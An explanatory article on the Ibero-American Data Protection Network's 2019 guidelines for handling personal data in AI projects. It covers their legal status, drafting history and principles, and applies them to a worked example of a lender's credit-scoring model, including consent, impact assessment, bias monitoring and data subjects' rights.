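# The Ibero-American Data Protection Network's 2019 Specific Guidelines for AI Projects

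## What are the Guidelines, and what authority do they have?

RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019), or "the Guidelines", is a guidance document on handling personal data in artificial intelligence (AI) projects. The Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos (RIPD), or Ibero-American Data Protection Network ("the Network"), is a forum of data protection authorities from the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Europe and the Americas. These public bodies supervise how companies and governments use information about people. The Network's members approved the Guidelines on 21 June 2019 in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico, along with a shorter companion document, the General Recommendations. The Guidelines are about forty pages long and cover the principles and rights of data protection one by one, with advice for AI developers on each.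 They are not binding in themselves, but they have authority because the Network's members enforce national laws that contain many of the same principles.

### The Network and its model rules

The Network began at a meeting in La Antigua, Guatemala, in June 2003. In *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos*, a presentation for the Spanish Data Protection Agency, Muñoz del Arco credits the initiative to that agency and to delegations from 14 countries. Heads of state and government backed the new forum that November, in the final declaration of their summit in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia. The Network exchanges information, promotes legislation and publishes guidance, but it is not a regulator, and the power to impose sanctions stays with national authorities.

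For much of the Network's history, the pressing problem was that many countries had no data protection law to enforce. By Muñoz del Arco's count, ten countries in the region had such laws before 2016, and 14 American countries had one by 2023. The Network responded with a model that legislatures could copy or adapt, RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017) ("the 2017 Standards"). In June 2016 the members asked INAI, then Mexico's data protection authority and the Network's president, to write the draft. INAI presented it in Montevideo in November, and members sent comments through December. The resulting text was discussed at a workshop in Cartagena de Indias in May 2017. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the Organization of American States took part, and a unit of the European Commission joined by video. The members approved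 the text unanimously in Santiago de Chile that June. The acknowledged models for the 2017 Standards include the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Council of Europe's Convention 108 on automated processing of personal data, and the privacy frameworks of the OECD and of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum.

A rule in the 2017 Standards becomes binding when a national legislature enacts it. The Network describes the Standards as orienting guidelines, flexible enough for states to adopt without contravening their domestic law. Data protection authorities approved them in a closed session of their own meeting. Parts of the text nevertheless read like a treaty, since the preamble is in the name of "the Ibero-American States" and, under one recital, national laws must adopt the text's benchmarks. Rules in the revised version, RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de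 los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026), also become binding when a national legislature enacts them. Its preamble cites both of the 2019 AI texts.

Albornoz (2021), in *El titular de datos personales, parte débil en tiempos de auge*, classes the 2017 Standards, the Guidelines and the General Recommendations as soft law, which is guidance that isn't binding but may still shape legislation and how regulators apply it. Albornoz, a legal scholar in Mexico, also sees the three together as the beginnings of a regional data protection system. The Guidelines are two steps removed from enforceable law because they advise on how to apply the Standards, which are themselves only a model for legislation. Peru's regulator, for example, can fine a developer for breaching Peruvian law but not for ignoring the Guidelines. Where Peruvian law contains the same duty, the Guidelines give some idea of what the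 regulator may expect.

The wording of RIPD's Guidelines reflects their modest status, but unevenly. They defer to national law on what form consent may take, whether a minor can give it, and which projects need an impact assessment (a documented study of the risks to people, made before processing starts). Elsewhere they alternate between "must" and "it is suggested" from one item to the next. The difference has no legal consequence unless the "must" repeats what a national statute already requires.

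### Controllers, processors and legal bases

The 2017 Standards also supply the vocabulary. Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person, and the data subject (*titular*) is that person. The controller (*responsable*) decides why and how to use the data. A processor (*encargado*) is an outside provider that handles the data for the controller and on its instructions, with no say over the scope or content of the work.

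If a lender hires a software firm to train a credit-scoring model on its loan records, the lender is the controller, the firm is its processor, and the borrowers are the data subjects. In AI work, these roles can shift without anyone intending it. RIPD warned in a footnote to the Guidelines that an organisation becomes a controller if it has enough freedom and expertise to decide which data to obtain and how to apply its own analytical techniques. A software firm that sought extra data on its own judgement would therefore take on a controller's duties, including the duty to have a legal basis.

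A legal basis is the ground that makes a use of personal data lawful. Article 11 of the 2017 Standards provides nine:

- the data subject's consent;
- a court order or a reasoned order from a competent public authority;
- the exercise of a public authority's own powers;
- the defence of the data subject's rights before a public authority;
- a contract with the data subject, or steps towards one;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
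- the vital interests of the data subject or another person;
- a public interest laid down in law;
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or rights outweigh them.

Public authorities carrying out their functions cannot use the last of these grounds. For everyone else, one ground is enough, but the controller must still follow the other principles, including keeping the data accurate, secure and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

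### From Brussels to Naucalpan

The Guidelines grew out of a wider discussion among regulators. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) first discussed AI and robotics in Marrakech in 2016. It adopted its *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The French and Italian authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote the declaration, and 14 other authorities co-sponsored it, including those of Argentina and Mexico. Nearly a hundred authorities attended the closed session, according to the Council of Europe's *Annual global conference of data protection authorities*.

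The declaration has six principles: AI should respect human rights and be fair; those responsible should stay vigilant and accountable for its effects; systems should be more transparent and intelligible; designers should build in privacy and ethics from the start; individuals should be able to exercise their rights; and unlawful bias should be reduced. The conference also set up a permanent working group to develop further guidance and opened the declaration to public comment.

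The Network's introduction to the Guidelines mentions the declaration as background, but several items of advice are close to translations of it. For example, the declaration calls for a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects and, where that right does not apply, a right to challenge the decision. The Guidelines' chapter on data subjects' rights contains the same two-part formula. The advice to keep AI systems consistent with the original purposes of the data, and the advice that systems should facilitate human development and not obstruct it, also follow the Brussels wording. None of these passages has a footnote. The Network's main addition was a legal frame, which it created by placing general commitments under particular articles of the 2017 Standards.

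Two public consultations took place around this time, and they are easy to confuse. Al Sur, a coalition of Latin American digital rights groups, responded to the ICDPPC's consultation on its declaration. ADC's *Ética y protección de datos en la inteligencia artificial* reproduces the comments, which nine organisations signed on 25 January 2019. They asked the ICDPPC to recognise groups in situations of special vulnerability, citing predictive policing software in Uruguay, a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and a new Chilean system for scoring risks to children. They also argued that consent should add to a controller's other duties and never replace them. The Guidelines contain a comparable rule, that the principles apply whatever the legal basis, but the similarity does not show that the coalition influenced the Network. The drafters also could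 not have used the ICDPPC's finished report on the responses, because ICDPPC (2019) scheduled its presentation for the conference in Tirana, which met after the Guidelines were approved in Naucalpan.

The other consultation was the Network's own, on the Guidelines, and very little about it is public. According to a note at the front of the document, the Network put the text out for comment and considered the observations in writing the final version. The note gives no dates and names no respondents, and the published record does not show who wrote the Guidelines or what the consultation changed. By contrast, the preface to the 2017 Standards sets out each stage of their drafting.

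The Guidelines' acceptance of tacit consent may reflect Mexican influence. Under tacit consent, a person who has seen the privacy notice and does not object counts as having agreed. Albornoz found this surprising because the 2017 Standards do not provide for tacit consent, whereas Mexico's data protection law for the private sector does. INAI had also drafted the Standards, and the approval took place in Mexico. This evidence is circumstantial, and another authority could as easily have proposed the clause.

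### The companion text

The General Recommendations are ten short directions. As Albornoz lists them, they are to comply with local rules on personal data; carry out privacy impact studies; build in privacy, ethics and security by design and by default; put the principle of accountability into practice; design suitable data governance in organisations that develop AI products; adopt measures to uphold the data protection principles; respect data subjects' rights and provide effective ways to exercise them; ensure data quality; use anonymisation tools; and increase trust and transparency.

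RIPD presents the Guidelines as a more detailed complement to the General Recommendations. In practice the two texts cover much the same subjects. For example, the General Recommendations set out the minimum contents of an impact assessment: a description of the processing, an evaluation of the specific risks, and the measures to deal with them. The Guidelines add the circumstances that call for an assessment, the elements of risk identification, periodic review, and record-keeping in case of an inspection.

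The General Recommendations and the Guidelines correspond only loosely. The Guidelines expand the single recommendation on principles into ten headings, but they cover anonymisation, which has its own recommendation, in a few lines under other headings. A manager could read the ten recommendations in a few minutes and know roughly what to ask for, but someone building a system would need the Guidelines. The General Recommendations seem to have circulated more widely. Muñoz del Arco's selection of the Network's key products includes them and omits the Guidelines, and a notice for English-speaking lawyers on JD Supra consists of the headings of the ten recommendations.

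### How the Guidelines are built

After an introduction and an overview, the Guidelines have four substantive parts: ten principles, the duties of processors, the rights of data subjects, and two preventive measures. The subject of each part comes from particular articles of the 2017 Standards.

| Subject | Articles | Core of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | 11 | Have a legal basis |
| Lawfulness | 14 | Comply with domestic and international law |
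| Fairness (*lealtad*) | 15 | Avoid deception and unjust discrimination |
| Transparency | 16 | Tell data subjects about the processing |
| Purpose | 17 | Keep to specified, explicit and legitimate purposes |
| Proportionality | 18 | Use the minimum data necessary |
| Quality | 19 | Keep data accurate; delete or anonymise them when no longer needed |
| Accountability (*responsabilidad*) | 20 | Be able to demonstrate compliance |
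| Security | 21 | Protect the data and report breaches |
| Confidentiality | 23 | Limit access to authorised people and processes |
| Processors | 33–34 | Act under contract, on the controller's instructions |
| Data subjects' rights | 24–32 | Provide access, correction, deletion, objection, portability, restriction and safeguards against automated decisions |
| Privacy by design and by default | 38 | Build protection in before collecting data |
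| Impact assessment | 41 | Study high-risk processing before it starts |

Throughout, the Guidelines first restate an article of the 2017 Standards, usually under a question such as what the principle consists of, and then apply it to AI in a bulleted list headed "specific guidelines". The difference matters when quoting the document, because the Network's advice on AI is in the bullets. The long passage on notifying security breaches, for instance, restates the Standards and is not specific to AI.

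The Guidelines have no section on two of the four preventive measures in the 2017 Standards, the data protection officer (article 39) and self-regulation schemes (article 40). They do mention self-regulation under accountability.

The Guidelines are organized by legal principle rather than by project stage, which suits a lawyer checking compliance article by article but is less convenient for a project team. A team choosing training data would have to look under legitimation, fairness, purpose, proportionality and quality. The impact assessment ought to precede the processing, but it is the last subject before the glossary. The layout also leads to repetition, so the advice to supervise outside AI providers appears under both accountability and processors, and a warning against deepening structural inequalities appears under both fairness and accountability.

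The outside sources are mostly European. RIPD cites the GDPR on standardised icons for privacy notices and on the meaning of scientific research. It cites the Council of Europe's guidelines on AI and data protection, which Mantelero dates to 2019 in *El tratamiento de datos en entornos digitales*, for advice on examining the quality, origin and quantity of training data. On "dynamic or online" models, it refers readers to the Norwegian data protection authority's 2018 report on AI and privacy. It also cites an OECD glossary for a definition of synthetic data, and EU guidelines on data portability. No footnote cites a Latin American statute, court ruling or AI system, so the document's regional character comes almost entirely from the 2017 Standards.

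The glossary's four entries only expand names or abbreviations. The one for "IA" reads, in full, "Inteligencia Artificial". The Guidelines therefore do not define AI or give a test for whether, say, a simple statistical scoring formula counts. This matters little for much of the advice, because the underlying duties in the 2017 Standards apply to the use of personal data, whatever the technique. It matters more for advice that applies only when AI is present, such as telling people when they are interacting with an AI application, because the controller has to decide what counts as AI.

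## What should a team do before an AI system goes into use?

Suppose the lender in the earlier example holds ten years of repayment records and wants a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. It has no data scientists, so it hires an outside firm to train the model. The customers gave their details to get loans, and the lender never told them it might use their payment histories to train a model. Before the firm receives any records, the lender has to decide exactly what it wants them for and find a legal basis for that use.

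### Naming the purpose

In the Guidelines, RIPD advises controllers to name AI use explicitly among their purposes, to settle those purposes as early in development as possible, and to explain them in everyday language. A lender's notice containing only the words "artificial intelligence" would meet the first recommendation, but customers would learn very little from it, because AI is a technique that the lender could use for marketing as easily as for lending. The advice on consent is stricter, since a request for consent has to concern specific purposes, not processing in general. A usable notice would explain that the lender trains a model on repayment histories to estimate whether future applicants will repay.

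The old records are a harder case. Article 17 of RIPD's 2017 Standards allows a controller to use data for a new purpose only if one of the nine legal bases covers the new use. The Guidelines differ in two ways. If the new purpose is compatible with the original one, they advise only informing the data subjects so that they can make a decision. If it is incompatible, they mention only fresh consent, although article 17 would accept any of the nine bases. RIPD gives no test of compatibility. The lender could argue that building a credit model is part of running a loan business, while a customer who paid off a loan five years ago could reasonably answer that it has nothing to do with that loan. The lender would be safer treating training as a new purpose.

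The lender may also want to buy data, such as the instalment records of a chain of furniture shops. In an easily missed item at the end of its list on transparency, RIPD advises checking that the organisation that first collected the data told people about the AI use. This is demanding, because shops that collected their records for billing and delivery probably never mentioned AI, and the item has no exception for a buyer with its own legal basis. Unless the shops' notices covered this use, the lender should do without the records or go back to the customers.

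A "dynamic or online" model keeps adjusting itself as new data arrive after launch, unlike a static model, which learns from one fixed set of records. If the lender chose a dynamic model, it would train on each new borrower's payments throughout the loan, and its behaviour could drift away from what the lender had described. RIPD advises "special care" in explaining the purpose of such models but does not say what that care involves. A sensible minimum would be to tell new borrowers that training continues, and to review the notice whenever the lender starts using the model for a different purpose.

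### Finding a legal basis

The contract basis is a poor fit for the lender's plan because it covers processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject, and the lender can administer a past customer's loan without training a model on it. The legitimate interests basis looks more promising, provided that the customers' interests and rights do not outweigh the lender's. The Guidelines reproduce this basis in full when they restate article 11, but omit it from the shorter list of examples in the AI-specific advice that follows.

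Scientific research is on that shorter list, even though it is not among the nine bases that RIPD sets out. The confusion probably comes from article 17.3 of RIPD's 2017 Standards, under which further use of data for scientific research in the public interest is not incompatible with the original purpose. That rule removes an objection about purpose but does not supply a legal basis. A university that studied default patterns would still need consent, a public interest laid down in law, or another of the nine bases. A few pages later, under purpose, the Guidelines correctly treat research only as a question of compatibility. The Guidelines add in a footnote that "scientific research" is hard to define, and they defer to national law on its meaning. The lender cannot rely on research under any reading, because it is building a commercial product.

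Under the principle of lawfulness, RIPD also tells controllers to look for other laws that deal with personal data, such as health, financial or banking law, and suggests reviewing case law and soft law on human rights. For a lender, rules on bank secrecy and credit reporting could prohibit a use of data that article 11 would allow.

### Three forms of consent

If the lender decides to ask its customers, the Guidelines offer three forms of consent, on condition that national law does not exclude them.

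| Form | How the customer gives it | Position under the 2017 Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit | Does not object after learning of the privacy notice | Conflicts with article 12 |
| Express | States agreement orally, in writing, electronically or by unmistakable signs | Meets article 12 |
| Express and written | Signs by hand or electronically, gives a fingerprint, or uses another authorised means of identification | Meets article 12, and article 9 requires it where consent is the ground for using sensitive data |

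Tacit consent is hard to reconcile with RIPD's 2017 Standards, which the Guidelines are meant to apply. Article 2 of the Standards defines consent as free, specific, unequivocal and informed. Article 12 requires the controller to prove beyond doubt that the person consented through a declaration or a clear affirmative action, and silence is neither. The Guidelines also state that a controller relying on tacit consent needs no record of the customer's authorisation, so the lender could show an inspector only that the customer had not complained. The Guidelines' list of the qualities that consent should have includes only "free" and "informed". A requirement of specific purposes appears a few items later, but there is no general requirement that consent be unequivocal.

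Albornoz reads article 12 as requiring active consent and cites a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not consent. That court has no authority over Latin American law and ruled after the Network had approved the Guidelines, but the EU rules it applied were a model for the 2017 Standards.

The proviso about national law reduces the harm, because tacit consent is unavailable in a country whose statute follows article 12. But the proviso gives no protection in countries without a data protection statute, where developers are most likely to treat the Guidelines as the only rules.

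The wording suggests that at least two of the three forms of consent come from Mexico. Albornoz quotes article 8 of Mexico's 2010 law for the private sector, which defines express consent as consent given orally, in writing, by electronic or optical means, by any other technology or by unmistakable signs. The Guidelines have the same list with the last two items reversed. Article 8 also contains Mexico's provision on tacit consent. The similar wording is stronger evidence of Mexican influence than the place of the meeting.

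Even in Mexico, this lender might not have been able to treat silence as consent. In a 2023 criterion, INAI classed the salary figure used for social security contributions as financial data and concluded that its use and transfer required express consent. A record of missed loan payments seems at least as financial as a salary, so it might require express consent too.

Whichever form it uses, the lender should document consent, offer a free and simple way to refuse, and keep a list of customers who refuse the use of their data for purposes outside their loan relationship. It can then exclude those customers before it sends the file to the firm. The Guidelines' list on consent doesn't cover withdrawal, but article 12 of RIPD's 2017 Standards lets people revoke consent at any time, so the lender has to keep updating the exclusion list after the first export.

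### Can a customer really consent?

A lender could follow all of this and still obtain consent that means little. Albornoz argues that AI makes data subjects the weak party in the transaction because they have less information and less economic power.

Privacy notices are long, unclear and technically difficult, and many people accept them without reading. Companies also design the consent screen, and people tend to take a preselected option as a recommendation. Companies do not want to reveal their algorithms, and if an algorithm keeps learning, any description of it may become outdated. A few large firms control services that people want or need, and people in effect have to hand over personal data to use them. Albornoz concludes that consent may be formally valid but of low quality, and that a challenge to its validity could leave the company without a legal basis for processing the data.

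The argument is about large private companies such as Google and Facebook, and Albornoz accepts that the economic imbalance is smaller when the controller is a small or medium-sized business. Much of the reasoning still applies to a local lender, because someone who urgently needs a loan is not in a strong position to refuse a clause about model training.

One scholar whom Albornoz discusses thinks regulation cannot fix informed consent, and another suggests collective bargaining between data subjects and controllers. Albornoz would keep consent but rely on it less, and finds the remedies in the Network's two AI texts: privacy by design, privacy by default and impact assessments. These measures protect people who never read a notice, but they depend on the stronger party to carry them out. A lender, for example, writes its own impact assessment, and the borrower has no part in it and may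 never see it. Albornoz partly recognises this problem, and hopes that companies will come to see privacy as good for their reputation and will involve the people affected in decisions about data governance.

### Choosing the data

Once the lender has settled on a purpose and a legal basis, it can decide which fields to put in the training file. RIPD advises first asking whether the system needs personal data at all, and whether a less invasive method would achieve the same aim. If personal data are necessary, developers should study where they will apply the model, choose data relevant to that use, and examine the data's quality, nature, origin and quantity. They should remove unnecessary, redundant or marginal data during development and training. Nobody can know at the start exactly which data an algorithm will need, so RIPD recommends repeating the review as the work goes on.

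The lender's file might contain payment dates, amounts, postcodes, telephone numbers and free-text notes written by call-centre staff. A note such as "late in March because of surgery" is health information, and article 9 of RIPD's 2017 Standards prohibits the use of sensitive data except in a few cases, such as when the person has given express written consent. The simplest solution is to leave the notes out.

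RIPD also argues for restraint on technical grounds, because irrelevant data can lead an algorithm to coincidental correlations. In a sample of *n* customers, about one in twenty fields with no real connection to repayment will still show a correlation with it stronger than 2/√*n*, in either direction. With 400 customers that threshold is 0.1, so a file with 200 irrelevant fields would contain about ten that falsely appear to predict default. A model that used them would do well on the training records and worse on new applicants.

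By the same arithmetic, the advice to collect the "minimum number" of personal data is ambiguous. Removing irrelevant fields reduces the number of false patterns, but removing customers makes the remaining false patterns stronger, because the threshold falls as the number of customers rises, reaching 0.01 at 40,000. The Guidelines do not distinguish between the two. For the lender, the sensible reading is to be strict about fields and to justify the number of customers by the accuracy the model needs.

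RIPD also recommends techniques that make the data less revealing. With pseudonymisation, the lender replaces names and account numbers with codes and keeps the key separately. The lender can still identify the customers, so the records remain personal data and every principle still applies. Only anonymised data fall outside the 2017 Standards, and Albornoz warns that large data sets make it easier to identify people again after anonymisation. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. They could let the lender build and debug its software without seeing any customer's history, but someone normally has to process the real records to generate them, and that processing also needs a legal basis.

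### The impact assessment

The lender should carry out its impact assessment now, while it can still change the plan cheaply. Article 41 of RIPD's 2017 Standards requires one only where the processing is likely to involve a high risk to data subjects. The Guidelines restate that rule and then ask for an assessment whenever any one of three conditions holds:

- the project processes personal data;
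- it uses a kind of AI that people could perceive as particularly intrusive;
- its results could lead to actions or decisions that affect data subjects.

The Guidelines list three conditions and require an assessment if any one of them is met. One condition is that the project processes personal data, which every project within the scope of the Guidelines does, so the other two add nothing. Taken literally, the list removes the high-risk threshold and requires an assessment for a system that sorts office email as well as for one that refuses loans. RIPD may have meant the three conditions to apply together, which would be close to a high-risk test, but the text clearly requires only one. In its discussion of proportionality, RIPD only "suggests" an assessment and refers back to article 41.

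The literal reading is reasonable because a team cannot know that a project is low-risk until it has looked at the risks, and a short written assessment is a reasonable way to do that. The drawback is that small developers may start to treat the assessment as a form to fill in. The Guidelines are not binding, so a team has to do an assessment only where national law requires one, though it would be wise to do a brief one elsewhere. The lender should do one under either reading, since its model will influence who gets credit. Its project may well also count as high-risk and require a data protection officer under article 39 of RIPD's 2017 Standards, which lists factors such as the number of data subjects and the technology used.

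The assessment itself has the following steps:

1. Evaluate whether each operation is necessary for the purpose and proportionate to it.
2. Identify the potential risks to data subjects in the context of the AI use, including risks from analysing sensitive data.
3. Evaluate the risks to the rights and freedoms that national law protects.
4. Evaluate the existing and planned measures against those risks.
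5. Review the processing periodically to see whether the measures work as expected.
6. Document the assessment, so that the authority can see it during an inspection or dispute.

For the lender, necessity might depend on whether the model would predict default better than the simple rule its loan officers already use. If it would not, the case for processing thousands of histories is weak. RIPD does not say when a controller should abandon a project, nor does it include a step for consulting customers. Its closest recommendation, listed under security, is that controllers involve interested parties throughout the system's life in resolving conflicts between data protection principles and the system's requirements.

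### The contract with the outside firm

The firm should not receive the file until it has signed a contract. Article 34 of RIPD's 2017 Standards, which the Guidelines repeat, requires the contract to describe the processing, its purpose and duration, the types of data and the categories of data subjects. It also requires ten clauses. Under these, the firm must:

- follow the lender's instructions;
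- use the data for no other purpose;
- apply security measures;
- report breaches to the lender;
- keep the data confidential;
- delete the data, return them or pass them to a new processor when the work ends;
- transfer them to nobody else, with limited exceptions;
- allow inspections;
- keep records that prove compliance;
- cooperate with the lender in complying with national law.

RIPD also calls for constant supervision of outside AI providers and specific instructions on how they may use the data, because the line between controller and processor is hard to draw in AI development. Under article 34, a processor becomes a controller when it disobeys its instructions and makes its own decisions about the processing. The footnote about firms that become controllers adds that this can happen even without disobedience, if the lender leaves the processor too much freedom.

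This is difficult in practice because clients hire AI firms for their expertise. But the footnote concerns a firm that is free to decide both which data to obtain and how to apply its own techniques. The lender can therefore set the list of fields and the purpose, and let the firm choose the algorithm. If the firm wants another field, it should ask, and the lender should record its answer.

The standard clauses require the firm to delete or return the data but do not mention the model trained on that data, so the lender should specify who keeps the model and whether the firm may reuse it for other clients. The Guidelines also omit article 35 of RIPD's 2017 Standards, which covers subcontracting. If the firm plans to train the model on another company's servers and that company will process the records, article 35 requires the lender's prior written authorisation or an express term in the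 contract.

### Building the system

Privacy by design means taking protective measures when planning a system and before collecting data. Privacy by default means that the system uses the minimum of data and does not make them accessible to an indefinite number of people, without the data subject having to do anything. RIPD asks developers to treat privacy as a requirement of the system's architecture and to propose technical measures before a risk materialises. The lender could have its export software drop names and free-text notes automatically, so that protection does not depend on an employee remembering to delete a column. It should also make sure at this stage that it can find and correct one customer's data later, when people exercise their rights. RIPD also says developers should "adapt the logic of the algorithms" to guarantee security by default, but this is too vague to act on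 without further guidance.

When choosing security measures, the controller has to weigh factors including the risk to data subjects, the sensitivity of the data, the number of people, the state of the art and the cost. For AI, RIPD recommends documenting risks from the start of development, making systems resistant to attack, keeping data traceable and auditing systems in critical contexts. The Guidelines do not name any attacks specific to machine learning, but two are relevant to the lender. Someone could corrupt the training records to distort the model, or query the finished model to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training file. The lender also has to protect the firm's working copy as carefully as its own database, because the duty to report breaches covers every phase of processing, including training.

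To protect confidentiality, RIPD advises controllers to define which staff and outside providers may use the AI system, and to consider contract clauses that set out their obligations. The duty of confidentiality continues after the relationship with the data subject ends, so a customer who closed an account years ago has the same protection as a current one.

### Records and tests before launch

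Under the accountability principle, RIPD tells controllers to keep documentation that supports the choice of data and shows how the developers built the algorithm and whether they tested it adequately before use. This is among the most useful items in the Guidelines, because an authority that investigates a complaint two years later will have little other evidence. A lender, for example, should be able to show why each data field was relevant and where it came from. It should also record who was responsible for each decision in design, development and deployment.

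The Guidelines let the controller decide what counts as an adequate test and set no minimum accuracy or method. A lender could reasonably train a credit model on loans from the first eight years and test it on loans from the last two. If the model predicts the early loans well and the later ones badly, it has probably learned coincidences or patterns that have since changed. The lender should also check the errors for bias against particular groups before launch. It should keep the results and a description of the file, but not necessarily the file itself, since article 19 of RIPD's 2017 Standards requires controllers to delete or anonymise data they no longer need. If the model fails the test, the lender can decide not to launch it, and its loan officers can keep using their existing rule.

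## What should a team do once the system affects people?

Suppose the model passes its tests and the lender starts using it. A woman who repaid an earlier loan from the lender applies online for a second one. The model estimates her risk of default at 20%, above the lender's limit of 15%, and the lender refuses her within a minute. Her old account shows two missed payments, and she is sure one is a mistake. Some of her options now depend on duties the lender should have been meeting before she applied.

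### Checking for bias

RIPD's Guidelines list ten traits that a model must not emphasise if this leads to arbitrary discrimination: gender, disability, race or ethnicity, health, genetic status, sexual orientation, religion or other beliefs, political views, union membership and economic condition. RIPD does not define "arbitrary", but the qualification matters because a credit model that ignored economic condition would be useless. A lender can reasonably consider how much of an applicant's income already goes on debts. It would have more trouble defending a model that marked down everyone in a poor district, even if the district helped predict default.

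Leaving the ten traits out of the training file does not prevent discrimination, since a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin or income. Article 29 of RIPD's 2017 Standards is better suited to such cases because it prohibits automated processing that has the effect of discriminating on grounds such as ethnic origin, beliefs, health or sexual orientation, even with consent. It does not list gender, disability or economic condition, although article 15 treats any unjust or arbitrary discrimination as unfair.

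RIPD also calls for constant monitoring of the model for bias, with reports and statistics that the controller can analyse. It lets the controller choose the statistics, and refusal rates are an obvious start. Suppose a lender's model refuses 30% of women and 20% of men. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap is about five times its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance), so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 of each, the gap is barely larger than its standard error, so a small lender could conclude almost nothing from it.

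Even a real gap may have an acceptable cause, such as a difference in existing debts. The lender would therefore want to compare the model's predictions with actual repayments, but it has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, it would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants above the 15% limit and accept some losses.

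This gap in the records matters because RIPD warns against decisions that increase structural inequalities. If loan officers used to turn away street vendors and others without payslips, the training file contains few of them and the model's estimates for them are unreliable. Each new refusal keeps them out of the next training file. The warning also covers "harm or suffering" to individuals or groups, which is too broad to apply literally, since almost any refusal of credit harms someone.

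Monitoring can also require data the lender does not have. The lender cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing its applicants' ethnic origin, which is sensitive data and would normally require express written consent. Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, found the same conflict between privacy and fairness in a model that the country's welfare administration built to predict sickness absence. The Guidelines call for both minimal data and constant monitoring, but do not address the conflict. As a compromise, the lender could ask applicants to volunteer their ethnic origin, keep the answers away from lending staff and the training file, and report only totals. However, the volunteers may not be typical of all applicants.

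### Telling people about the system

As part of fairness, RIPD tells controllers not to deceive people about whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. The rule plainly covers a chatbot with a human name and photograph, and arguably also a refusal letter signed by a loan officer who never saw the application.

Article 16 of RIPD's 2017 Standards sets the minimum content of a privacy notice:

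- the controller's identity and contact details;
- the purposes of the processing;
- any transfers of the data, with the recipients and reasons;
- how to exercise the rights of access, rectification, deletion, objection and portability;
- the source of any data that did not come from the person.

For AI, the Guidelines add an express statement that the processing is automated. As good practice, they suggest keeping people informed of how automated decisions may affect them, so they can ask for human intervention. The team should therefore have told the applicant, before she submitted the form, that a model would assess it and how she could reach a person.

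RIPD encourages controllers to present this information in new ways, such as videos, cartoons and standard icons, and to build a reusable set of defined terms, but it does not propose any particular icons. A lender could use an icon to warn the applicant that a computer will make the decision, but not to explain a refusal. Icons also work best when many companies use the same set, which one lender cannot arrange alone.

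The Guidelines' suggestion of a privacy dashboard is more practical. People could use it to change their settings, update their data and correct their profile across several services. A lender would have to limit what borrowers could edit, or they could erase records of missed payments. The applicant might be able to change her address herself but only flag the disputed payment for staff to check.

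### How much explanation is enough?

The Guidelines set different standards for explaining a model in notices and in responses to access requests. RIPD asks that notices cover the basic aspects of how the model works, including how it weights and correlates the data, but says they don't need to explain the algorithms in full. When people request access, it asks controllers to explain the logic of the algorithms, if possible with the variables and their weights, and to describe the types of input and the expected output. Controllers should also consider letting these people check their profile and its sources.

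A simple model shows how the two might fit together. Suppose the lender uses logistic regression, a common technique for credit scoring that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.5 + 0.8*m* + 1.5*d* − 0.1*j*

Here *p* is the probability of default, *m* the number of missed payments on earlier loans, *d* the share of income spent on debts, and *j* the number of years in the current job. The applicant has two missed payments, spends 40% of her income on debts and has been in her job for a year. Her total is −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%.

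The lender could name the three factors in the notice and tell every applicant that missed payments count heavily. If this applicant makes an access request, the lender could give her her own three values and the three weights. Read this way, the two pieces of advice are compatible, because the access reply adds detail to the summary in the notice.

In a model this simple, the weights are nearly the whole algorithm, so a full reply to an access request would disclose what the advice on notices allows the lender to leave out. A neural network may have millions of internal weights, none of which belongs to a single variable. The lender could then offer only an estimate of each variable's influence, which the words "if possible" seem to allow. RIPD does not discuss trade secrets. Under article 32 of its 2017 Standards, national law may let a controller refuse access if it proves legitimate reasons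 that outweigh the person's interests, so the lender's duty to reveal its weights will vary by country.

The advice on notices ends weakly, by saying that the information should not affect the user experience. A lender could use this as an excuse to disclose very little. *Principios de transparencia y explicabilidad en el tratamiento de datos personales* (Brian Nougrères, 2023), a report to the UN General Assembly by the special rapporteur on privacy, repeats most of RIPD's advice on transparency but leaves out that sentence. It also quotes a more demanding list from the Spanish Data Protection Agency, which includes the age of the data, the relative importance of each item, the model's error rates and whether a qualified person supervises it.

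None of this explains why the lender refused this particular applicant. The most useful way to explain that is to calculate what would have changed the result. With one missed payment instead of two, her total would be −2.2 and her estimated risk 10%, well within the limit. She would then know that the lender refused her because of the disputed payment.

### Which rights help the applicant?

Her first step is an access request. Article 25 of RIPD's 2017 Standards entitles her to the data the lender holds about her and to information about how it uses that data. If her bank statements show that she made the disputed payment on time, article 26 entitles her to have the record corrected. The Standards do not expressly require the lender to run the model again, but the lender would struggle to justify a refusal based on a record it now knows is wrong. She would have less success asking it to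 correct the 20% estimate itself. The estimate is information about her, but a prediction is not inaccurate just because she intends to repay.

While the lender considers her request for correction, the right to restriction lets it store her data but not otherwise use them. The right also applies if the lender no longer needs the data but she needs them for a claim. Restriction suits her better than deletion, which could destroy the evidence of the lender's mistake.

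The right to object is of little use to the applicant who was refused a loan, because stopping the processing would not get her the loan. She must also have a legitimate reason arising from her particular situation, unless she is objecting to direct marketing. The right would help her if the lender began using her profile to advertise more expensive loans to her.

Portability might help her borrow elsewhere. She can obtain her data in a machine-readable format and, where technically possible, have the lender send them directly to a competitor, where a record of a repaid loan could be valuable. Article 30 excludes information that the lender inferred or derived from her data, so portability does not cover the 20% estimate. She can still ask to see the estimate through an access request, because the exclusion does not affect her other rights.

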